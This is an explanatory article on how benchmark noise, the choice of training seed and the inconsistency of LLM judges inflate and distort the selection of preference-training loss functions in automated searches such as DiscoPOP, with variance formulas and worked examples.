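# Winner's curse and benchmark noise in choosing the best of many candidate loss functions

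## How a search picks a loss function by its benchmark score

The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest of several noisy measurements to overstate the true value. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. In machine learning, researchers who test many variants of a training method on one benchmark and keep the top scorer will, on average, report a score that is too high, and may also keep the wrong variant.

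This happens, for example, in the automated search for preference losses, the functions that developers minimise when they train a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A search program produces dozens of candidate losses and trains one model with each. A second language model, the judge, grades each trained model's answers to a small set of questions, and the program keeps the candidates with the highest average grades.

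### Preference training and DPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then train it further on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. For this last stage, the developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, as a baseline.

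Most preference losses work with the log-ratio difference, ρ (rho):

ρ = log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The two models are identical at the start of training, so ρ is zero. ρ becomes positive if training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and negative if training lowers it.

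In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) write the loss for one pair as f(βρ), a general form taken from earlier work by Tang and colleagues. Training lowers the average of f(βρ) over all the pairs. Here f can be any function that maps one number to another. The positive constant β controls how far the model departs from the reference, according to the survey *RLHF* (2025).

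Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses

f(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

This is the logistic loss used in ordinary classification, with βρ as the score and the rater's preference as the label. DPO is the standard preference loss, so it is the control that a candidate loss has to beat.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −110. Partway through training, the new model gives them −112 and −114. The preferred answer has gained 8 and the rejected one has lost 4, so ρ is 12. With β = 0.05, βρ is 0.6 and the DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.44. Before training, the loss was log 2, or about 0.69. If the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction, making ρ −12, the loss would be about 1.04.

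The choice of f changes how strongly each pair affects the model during training, because the effect is proportional to the slope of f. For DPO, the size of the slope is 0.65 at βρ = −0.6 and 0.35 at βρ = +0.6. For the exponential loss, exp(−βρ), it is 1.82 and 0.55 at the same points, so training concentrates much more on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), it is 1 until βρ reaches 1 and zero after that. There are theoretical reasons to prefer one curve or another, but they don't settle which produces the best assistant, so researchers have to train the models and compare them.

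### The DiscoPOP search loop

Lu and colleagues handed the proposing of new curves to GPT-4. Their search is the best documented of its kind, and it usually goes by the name of the loss that came out of it, DiscoPOP (short for "Discovered Preference Optimization"). The models involved are long out of date by now. The loop itself is simple, and nothing in it depends on them:

1. GPT-4 receives a prompt with a few human-designed losses, DPO among them, as Python code, each with the benchmark score it earned. GPT-4 replies with a short rationale, a name and the code of a new loss.
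2. A unit test runs the code. If the test fails, the error message goes back to GPT-4, which tries again. Several proposals in the run log failed because they returned a single average where the training program expected one loss per pair.
3. The program trains a model with the new loss. It always starts from the same fine-tuned version of Gemma 7B, a Google model with about 7 billion parameters, and makes two passes over the same preference dataset. β stays at 0.05 and the other settings stay as they were for DPO. A run takes about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.
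4. The trained model answers the questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants. GPT-4, now in the role of judge, grades the answers, and the average grade becomes the "fitness" of the loss.
5. The fitness goes back to GPT-4 as a bare number, with a request for the next loss.

Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses in this way and catalogued the seven best. DiscoPOP, which blends the logistic and exponential losses in proportions that depend on ρ, ranked only sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. They singled it out because it did consistently well on other tasks. The researchers therefore used MT-Bench scores to guide GPT-4's proposals and to choose seven losses for closer study, but not to choose the final favourite.

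In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, each candidate's score most likely came from one training run and one pass through the benchmark, though this is not proven. The paper mentions no second training seed (the random starting state of a run, which determines things like data order) and no second set of answers for the candidates. Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and colleagues do average over repeats, using three independent runs in a side experiment on image classification and ten generations in a test on film reviews. The README in Sakana AI's public code is also consistent with a single pass. Its example of an MT-Bench evaluation sets the number of generations to 1, although that command scores a finished model and is not the search script.

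Cost is an obvious reason to train each candidate with only one seed. A hundred half-hour runs on eight GPUs take about 400 GPU-hours, and a second seed for every candidate would double that. Paying for the judge adds to the expense.

### What one verdict is worth on MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench to compare chat assistants on open-ended requests that have no answer key. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science knowledge, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

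The judge can either compare two models' answers side by side or grade each answer separately. *llm judge*, the guide to the benchmark's software, recommends the second method, in which GPT-4 marks every turn on a ten-point scale and the program averages the marks over all turns. Lu and colleagues used this software with its standard sampling settings.

The case for trusting such a judge rests on its agreement with people. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). The same 2023 paper warns that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between two models. This matters in a loss search because the candidates share their starting model, their data and every setting except the loss, so they may well differ only subtly.

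Eighty questions with two turns each give 160 scored answers, so one extra point on one answer raises the average by 1/160, or 0.00625. A lead of 0.05 between two losses is therefore eight points in total, such as one extra point on each of eight answers.

The scores in the run log come in steps even smaller than that. Some are odd multiples of 0.003125, which fits 160 verdicts if the judge sometimes gave half a point. One score, 7.60062893, equals 1208.5 divided by 159, which would fit if one verdict were missing. Two passes with whole-number verdicts could produce the same scores, so they are consistent with a single pass but don't prove it.

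One episode in the log shows how a step this small can influence the search. GPT-4 proposed a loss that was supposed to give older samples less weight, but in the code the weight depended only on a pair's position within its batch. The resulting model scored 7.871875, compared with 7.86875 for the best earlier proposal in the log, a lead equivalent to half a point on one verdict. GPT-4's next note described this as a slight increase in fitness and took it as a sign that emphasizing recent samples might help. The loss that GPT-4 then built on the idea of decaying weights scored 7.940625 and ended up among the seven. That loss may really be better, but the step that led to it provided no evidence for the idea, since a changed opinion about one answer could easily produce a half-point difference.

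The measured score of a loss function is the average verdict on the one model trained with it. Its true score is the average it would get over infinitely many training runs, questions, answers and verdicts of the same kind. Developers who want to use the loss care about its true score, but a search can rank candidates only by their measured scores.

### The winner's curse with dice

If you roll each of a hundred fair dice ten times and average the rolls for each die, the highest of the hundred averages will be about 4.8, even though every die has a true average of 3.5. No single average is biased. The overstatement comes entirely from picking the highest of the hundred. If you roll the winning die ten more times, the expected average is 3.5 again.

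Now suppose one of the dice is loaded and averages 4.0 in the long run, which makes it the best die. If each die is rolled ten times, the loaded die still has the highest average less than one time in ten, because any of the ninety-nine fair dice can beat it by luck.

When a search picks the loss with the highest benchmark score, that score tends to exceed the loss's true score, and another candidate may have a higher true score. The inflated score misleads readers who compare it with DPO's, because the winner's score is the highest of about a hundred, while DPO's is a single measurement that nobody picked for being high. The wrong choice hurts anyone who trains a model with the winning loss when one of the rejected losses was better.

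A more inflated winning score does not always mean a worse choice of loss. If all hundred losses are equally good, the choice doesn't matter, and only the reported score is wrong. If one loss is far better than the rest, it will win nearly every time and its score will need little correction. A search can both choose a worse loss and overstate its score when the real differences are no larger than the noise, which is a serious possibility when the losses all descend from DPO and a few close relatives.

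### What later searches select on

Later searches have used other measures to select candidates. Two look for learning rules for general reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) selects rules by their performance across a set of environments, and *RLDiscover* (2026) selects them by training results, giving more computing time to candidates that look promising. In *AutoPref*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) search for preference losses, as Lu and colleagues did, but for neural networks that plan routes and factory schedules. They rank each candidate by the quality of the solutions on validation problems after two short training runs, one from a random start and one from a partly trained network. They then freeze the selected loss, train new networks in full and score them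 on test sets of 100 to 10,000 problems.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar search for language models, which covers reinforcement-learning algorithms, including their loss functions. The search tested 64 algorithms and selected among them by a weighted average score on six sets of mathematics problems, without a judge. These four works are too few to show a trend, but this one shows that even without a judge, the selection score can be unsteady and depend on few problems. The best algorithm gained 4.6 points over the starting one, and its score on AIME25, a 2025 school competition, rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. Those percentages fit 8 and 13 correct answers out of 30. AIME25 has a weight of 0.2 in the average, so five more correct answers account for about 3.3 of the 4.6 points. The table with these results is labeled "held-out",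 but its overall column is the same weighted average that guided the search.

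## Noise from training runs, sampled answers and the choice of questions

A second training run with the same loss would almost certainly give a different MT-Bench score. A different training seed changes the order of the data, so the run produces a slightly different model, which may be a little better or worse overall. Chat models also pick each word at random from the likely ones, so one model can answer the same question well the first time and badly the second. The judge may also give the same answer a 7 once and an 8 the next time.

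The choice of questions also affects how candidates rank. One loss may produce a model that is good at mathematics and poor at roleplay, while another does the reverse, so their ranking depends on how many mathematics questions the benchmark contains. Statisticians call this the interaction between candidate and question. It differs from question difficulty, since a hard question lowers every candidate's score.

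### The variance formula

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and variances from independent sources add up. Suppose a developer trains S models with one loss, each model answers Q questions R times, and the judge grades every answer J times. The measured score is the average of all these verdicts, and its variance is

V = T/S + C/Q + A/(SQR) + G/(SQRJ).

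T is the variance between training runs, and C is the variance from the interaction between candidate and question. A is the variance between one model's answers to the same question, and G is the variance between the judge's verdicts on the same answer. The square root of V is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true score.

Each divisor counts the independent draws from one source. A model that answers each of 80 questions once gives 80 separate answers, so lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. But all 80 come from a single training run. If that run turned out 0.1 points better than the loss usually does, the average will be 0.1 points too high whether there are 80 questions or 8,000. Adding questions therefore shrinks the terms with C, A and G but not T/S, which shrinks only with more training runs.

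The table below works this out for T = 0.01, C = 0.14, A = 0.42 and G = 0.16, in squared points on the ten-point scale. These values are illustrative assumptions. T = 0.01 means that runs with the same loss typically differ from their average by 0.1 points.

| Training runs | Questions | Answers per question | Verdicts per answer | T/S | Other three terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
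| 1 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 4 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0036 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 800 | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.078 |

With these values, four training runs on the original 80 questions give a more precise score than one run on any number of questions, because the standard error from one run can't fall below 0.1. If T were a tenth as large, one run on 800 questions would be more precise, with a standard error of 0.044 compared with 0.062 for four runs on the original 80.

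The formula is slightly too simple, because two runs with the same loss can also differ in which questions they handle well, which would add a term divided by SQ. A can absorb that term when each model answers every question only once, but not when it gives several answers per question, because those answers all share the same model's strengths and weaknesses.

Developers can easily overlook T, because it can't be estimated from a single run. The usual error bar comes from the spread of one model's scores across the questions, and a training run that raises every score by 0.1 leaves that spread unchanged. The error bar therefore describes how precisely the benchmark measured that one model, but it is too narrow for judging how good the loss is.

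The other three variances do show up in the spread, but they are mixed together. If a candidate does unexpectedly well on one question, it may suit that question, its sampled answer may have been lucky, or the answer may have been graded too generously. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, likewise explains that in benchmarks generally, the interaction between model and question can't be separated from leftover noise without repeated trials.

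### Eighty questions, not 160 verdicts

Other sciences have long used error bars, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to apply them to language model benchmarks. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen pool of similar questions. The standard error of a model's average score is then the standard deviation of its question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions.

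That rule assumes that every question is an independent draw. MT-Bench's 160 verdicts are not independent, because the second turn of each question builds on the first. A model that misunderstands a problem in the first turn will often carry the mistake into the second. According to Lu and colleagues, the judge's second verdict also depends on both answers, which makes the two verdicts even more strongly correlated. It is therefore sensible to average each question's two turns into one observation, so n is 80.

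Treating the 160 verdicts as independent makes the standard error too small. If the two turns have a correlation of r, the correct standard error is √(1 + r) times as large, which is 22% more when r is 0.5 and 41% more when r is 1. The underestimate can be much larger on benchmarks with larger groups of related questions. For Anthropic models, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that assumes independence on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about the same passage.

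Suppose a model's scores on 80 questions have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of its average is then 2/√80, or 0.22, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.44 in each direction. The rise from 7.87 to 7.94 in the DiscoPOP log is much smaller than that.

The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue page *MT-Bench* lists published GPT-4 ratings of 34 chat models on the 80 conversations. The page gives no standard deviations, but it should be possible to calculate one from the ratings. The calculation also treats the 80 questions as a simple random sample, although MT-Bench fixes the number at ten per category. If new versions of the benchmark kept those proportions, differences between the categories would add no noise, and 0.22 would be somewhat too large.

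### Comparing two losses question by question

Much of the 0.22 is irrelevant to a search because it comes from some questions being harder than others, and all the candidates face the same questions. In a paired comparison, the developer subtracts one candidate's score from the other's on each question and then averages the 80 differences. If a hard question lowers both candidates' scores by 3 points, the difference doesn't change.

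The interaction between candidate and question remains even when both candidates answer the same questions. If one candidate is better at mathematics and the other at roleplay, the differences in their scores will be positive on some questions and negative on others, so a different set of questions would give a different average. Random variation in the answers and verdicts also remains, because each candidate has its own answers and verdicts.

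If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is also an assumption, the standard error of their average is 1.2/√80, or 0.13, and the 95% interval is about ±0.26. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.22, or 0.32. These two assumptions are consistent only if the candidates' question scores have a correlation of 0.82. That is plausible for models with the same starting point and training data, but randomness in the answers and verdicts lowers the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the differences would have a standard deviation of 2 points and the paired standard error would be 0.22. Pairing needs no extra evaluation, but it requires the scores on individual questions, not just a published table of averages.

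Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a benchmark can reliably detect. At the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), this is 2.8 standard errors. With the paired standard error of 0.13, which doesn't include variation between training seeds, a candidate has to be about 0.38 points better than DPO on MT-Bench for a single comparison to usually detect the difference.

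In an example, Miller calculates that a benchmark with scores from 0 to 1 needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 0.03. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired differences, but Miller's stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to about 727. That is still nine times as many as MT-Bench has.

If a developer cares only about the 80 questions, the term C/Q disappears, because a candidate that happens to suit those questions is better for that purpose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to do well on exactly that list. In the first row of the table above, removing C/Q lowers the standard error only from 0.138 to 0.131, since training luck, answers and verdicts still vary. But people who search for preference losses want a loss that makes better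 assistants in general, so for them C/Q counts as noise.

### Measured noise from answers and from questions

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured how much of the noise in a comparison comes from the answers and how much from the choice of questions. He calls the first prediction noise, which corresponds to A in the formula, and the second data noise, which in a paired comparison comes from C. Separating them required many answers from the same model to the same question. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he used about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, then compared all pairs of models with similar accuracy.

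On MATH500, the standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. The gap was larger for two models that started from the same checkpoint but were trained differently. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, their prediction noise was about six times their data noise. Candidates in a loss search resemble this pair much more than they resemble two unrelated models.

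If most of the noise comes from the answers, a developer can remove much of it without writing new questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models of about 50% accuracy must differ by 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. He recommends averaging for most controlled experiments and names experiments on loss functions among them.

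If a two-to-one ratio applied to the assumed 1.2 points on MT-Bench, sampling four answers per question would reduce the paired standard error from 0.13 to about 0.08. No number of answers could bring it below about 0.06, because the data noise would remain. The ratio may not hold for MT-Bench, since its judge scores answers on a ten-point scale, while Wang's benchmarks mark them as right or wrong.

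Noise from sampling answers is largest on benchmarks with few questions. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained with DPO answered mathematics problems under five sampling seeds, without retraining. The standard deviation of their scores across seeds was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on the large MATH benchmark and 4 to 6 points on AMC23, a much smaller set of competition problems.

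Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For example, suppose the model's chance of a correct answer on a true-or-false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the variance of a single question score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between the questions and 1/6 from random answers. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer. This removes the random part, but each question is now either always right or always wrong, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging over several answers can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same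 total.

These methods do not reduce T. When Wang averaged the scores of five consecutive checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, one model's lead over the other rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. This is strong evidence that one training run produced a better model than the other. But each model was trained only once, so repeating the training with new seeds might narrow or even reverse the lead.

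### How much the training seed matters

Measurements of T are scarcer, because each one requires several complete training runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models with various preference losses and tested them on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. For the version with 1.5 billion parameters, three runs per loss gave these results:

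| Loss | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.24 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 1.77 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 0.61 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 1.78 |

The models answered without random sampling and were graded against an answer key instead of by a judge, so the variation comes almost entirely from training. SimPO's deficit is far too large to be luck. IPO and KTO are much closer together. If the table's figures are right and the scores follow a bell curve, KTO would beat IPO in about one in four comparisons with one run each. With the larger 3-billion-parameter model, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

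Li's experiments originally missed this variation because the program never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data. Every run saw the same order and produced an identical model, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds and looked perfectly stable. The table shows the repeats after Li fixed the error. Anyone who repeats training runs to estimate T should first check that the resulting models differ.

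Standard deviations from three runs are also very imprecise. By the usual formula for normally distributed scores, the true value can lie anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. Li's table is therefore not good evidence that IPO is eight times as steady as KTO.

Other experiments had less seed noise relative to the effects they studied. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with a new variant over three seeds. The variant's advantage was about 4 percentage points, and the standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.5 points. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe their own internal states, DPO raised the main score by 0.089 on average over five seeds, and the standard deviation of the gain was 0.010. One run would have been enough to detect either effect. Seed noise becomes a problem when the candidates are nearly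 equal, as many variants of the same loss may well be.

An overall score can also hide differences between runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for physical reasoning, reports two runs each for SimPO and KTO. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, while the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On the 200 four-event questions, the KTO runs scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers. On the six-event questions, they both scored 14.5%. If a benchmark consisted mainly of four-event questions, the seed would seem to matter much more.

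In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek by fine-tuning on example answers, without preference pairs. They spent weeks building new training sets because the scores did not improve. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every difference between training sets that they had tried to explain. They estimated that the noise from training was about twice as large as the error from the choice of questions.

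Two of their runs nearly agreed and the third collapsed, so the noise may not follow a bell curve. In a search with one run per candidate, a collapse like that would eliminate a good loss without anyone noticing. But preference training may be steadier than ordinary fine-tuning. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training procedures over three seeds, and for all three base models, DPO's main score varied less between seeds than ordinary fine-tuning's did.

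None of these experiments measured seed noise on MT-Bench, so T = 0.01 in the formula is still a guess. The standard deviations for DPO range from a few tenths of a percentage point to several points, depending on the model and test, with no obvious way to convert them to MT-Bench's scale.

### How well MT-Bench separates models

In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench, promoted Arena-Hard as a replacement and tested how well each benchmark separates models. LMSYS checked whether the 95% confidence intervals overlapped for each of the 190 pairs among 20 leading chat models of the time. The intervals were separate for 43 pairs (22.6%) on MT-Bench and 166 pairs (87.4%) on Arena-Hard.

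The comparison is somewhat unfair to MT-Bench because two intervals can overlap even when a direct test, particularly a paired one, finds a significant difference. Differences other than length also contribute to the gap. LMSYS selected Arena-Hard's 500 prompts for difficulty, and the judge compares each answer with a reference model's answer twice, in both orders, for 1,000 verdicts. Still, MT-Bench was clearly the outlier, since AlpacaEval 2.0, with about 800 prompts, separated 83.2% of the pairs.

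MT-Bench did rank the 20 models, which ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2, in nearly the same order as human voters, with a rank correlation of 91.3%. It can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but the candidates in a loss search differ much less, so MT-Bench would probably separate even fewer of them.

Researchers who compare preference losses disagree about whether the judge causes the noise in benchmark scores. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that the same model often got different scores on a single MT-Bench question, and recommends AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard instead. In *SGDPO* (2025), GPT graded identical answers twice, and its verdicts were more consistent on MT-Bench than on AlpacaEval 2. Both findings can be true, because generating new answers adds noise that regrading the same answers cannot detect.

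*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is closer to a loss search. It describes seven training configurations, including DPO and two weighted variants, with GPT-4o as the judge. Six of the seven scored within 0.25 points of an off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 model on MT-Bench, and the researchers refer to the "noise floor" of a benchmark with 80 questions and a single judge. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% interval for each comparison would be ±0.26 points, without accounting for variation between training seeds.

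## How much the judge's verdicts vary

In the variance formula, G covers only the random differences between a judge's verdicts on the same answer. Judges also make systematic errors, which recur. Suppose careful human graders would give an answer a 7. If the judge gives it 6, 7, 7 and 8 on four attempts, its errors are random and the verdicts average 7. If it gives an 8 every time because the answer is long, the error is systematic, and averaging more verdicts won't remove it.

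A systematic error does no harm to a search if it affects all candidates equally. If a judge scores every model half a point too high, the ranking of DPO and the candidates stays the same. A bias towards long answers is worse, because some losses may produce wordier models than others. Such a model would gain a little on most questions, and more verdicts or questions would not remove that advantage. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges had less bias towards long answers and towards answers in a particular position, but still had some. Position bias arises only when a judge compares answers side by side, so MT-Bench's separate grading avoids it.

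Judges also consistently score some answers higher or lower than other judges do. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges each graded 977 Portuguese school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. When a judge graded the same essay again, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Its lasting disagreements with the other judges about particular essays had a standard deviation of about 59 points, after adjusting for each judge's overall strictness. Averaging four verdicts from the same judge would reduce the 43 to about 22 but leave the 59 unchanged. Unlike a general preference for longer answers, these disagreements at least partly cancel out over a whole benchmark.

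An error bar computed from repeated verdicts therefore covers only part of the judge's error. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes common practice for accounting for sampling variability but ignoring uncertainty about how good the judge is.

### Grading the same answer again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 questions with two good answers each. Each judge graded every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale and compared each pair 50 times. Grades for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so a single grade could be a point too high or too low.

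The answers in this experiment averaged above 9, which left little room for higher grades. The spread may be larger for models that score around 7.9, as the better DiscoPOP candidates did. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* also found that grades clustered near the top of the scale when 12 judges rated the same answers ten times each.

 

That 2025 paper adds that the bunching makes it harder to tell answers of different quality apart.

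*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five judges grade ten answers from each of five models to every MT-Bench question. It separated out the differences between questions, answers and judges, which left a standard deviation of 0.75 to 1.22 points, depending on the model, in the average grade of a question's two turns. This remaining variation includes the judges' lasting opinions about particular answers, so it is an upper limit on the random part. The remaining variation was largest for Qwen 2.5 7B, the model closest in size to the Gemma 7B that Lu and colleagues trained.

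Side-by-side verdicts vary too. In Yagubyan's comparisons, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Most of the disagreement came from 15 of the 29 questions, where 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. The order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so some of these reversals may come from position bias.

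On average, it took 11 repeats for the judge's majority verdict to match its 50-trial majority with 95% probability. For the 15 unstable questions, 15 repeats gave a probability of only 90%, and for the hardest, even 50 repeats did not reach 95%. But when a judge splits almost evenly between two answers, it would be more accurate to call them equal.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each on pairs of MT-Bench conversations. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.265 to 0.563 across the three judges.

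Other judges have been much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sorted 774 reports by AI agents into three categories, eight times each, and chose the same category every time for 91.1% of them. This could be because Opus 4.8 is a far stronger model than the judges above, or because three defined categories leave less room for doubt than a ten-point scale.

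The average score on a large benchmark can also stay nearly the same when verdicts on individual answers change. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge regraded 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers did not get the same score every time, yet no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same noise per answer, an average over 160 answers would vary about 7.5 times as much, by 0.013, or about 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

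Whether this much noise matters depends on how far apart the models' scores are. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini regraded samples of 200 answers ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of model scores but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

### What extra verdicts buy

Suppose verdicts on the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, slightly more than Yagubyan measured. Each verdict comes from a separate call to the judge, so the random errors are independent even for two turns of the same question. The judge's contribution to the standard error is then 0.7/√(160J), where J is the number of verdicts per answer.

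The table below adds the variation in the judge's verdicts to the other noise. It uses the previous section's illustrative values for one training run and 80 questions, each answered once.

| Verdicts per answer | Calls to the judge | Judge's part of the standard error | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.055 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 640 | 0.028 | 0.133 |
| 16 | 2,560 | 0.014 | 0.131 |

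Making sixteen times as many calls to the judge reduces its contribution to the noise by three quarters, but reduces the total noise by only 7%. Even if the judge's verdicts had no random variation, the other sources of noise would keep the total at 0.130.

The standard error from the judge's verdicts is √2 times as large for the difference between two candidates, or 0.078 with one verdict per answer, which is already larger than a lead of 0.05. By Miller's rule of 2.8 standard errors, a developer would need about 20 verdicts per answer to detect a real difference of 0.05 reliably, even if only the judge added noise. For a hundred candidates, that is 320,000 calls to the judge.

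A developer can make fewer of these calls by running extra trials only for comparisons whose verdicts vary. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 trials of each comparison to find the borderline ones, then 20 to 50 for those.

### Why a judge can vary at temperature zero

Setting the judge's temperature to zero looks like a cheaper solution, because identical requests should then produce identical verdicts. In practice, they often don't.

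The reason is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies changes in server load, and the resulting changes in batch size, as the main cause. If "7" and "8" are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the judge writes. It can also change an early word in the judge's explanation, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

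How much variation remains depends on the judge. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation, on the paper's own scale, was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. In Yagubyan's experiment, the share of verdicts against the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan suspects that the provider's servers cause the remaining variation, but position bias could explain part of it if the order of the answers still varied between trials.

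Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, repeatedly sent hosted judges identical requests at temperature zero to rank ten candidate solutions. They had required in advance an agreement of 0.99 between the original rankings and repeats the next day, but got 0.78. Four providers had similar problems, with typical agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. This was close to a worst case because the candidates were almost identical in quality. A ranking of ten can also change more easily than a single grade.

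Software that makes the calculations independent of batch size can fix the rounding problem, but it slows the model down. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the original version from Thinking Machines Lab slowed a model by 61.5%, and LMSYS reduced this to about 34%. The fix may not always work. When Zhu and Zhang ran a judge on their own server with such software, its verdicts were steadier only while the server was handling few requests. Many simultaneous requests raised disagreement 8.4-fold.

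A perfectly repeatable judge would not necessarily be more accurate. As with a model's answers, temperature zero can turn a random error into a fixed one. A judge that gives a 7 in 60% of attempts and an 8 in 40% averages 7.4, but at temperature zero it always gives a 7. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested judges on whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources. Qwen 3 matched human labels 79.4% of the time with a single random verdict, 80.6% with the majority of three and 79.2% with random sampling switched off. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other two judges.

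### Why agreement with people doesn't settle small differences

The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts on MT-Bench excludes ties, and guessing would give 50%. With ties included, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports 66% agreement for side-by-side comparison and 60% for grading answers separately, the method used in the DiscoPOP search, while guessing would give 33%. Excluding ties cut the votes for separate grading from 1,280 to 739. The excluded cases are the close ones, which matter most in a search among similar losses.

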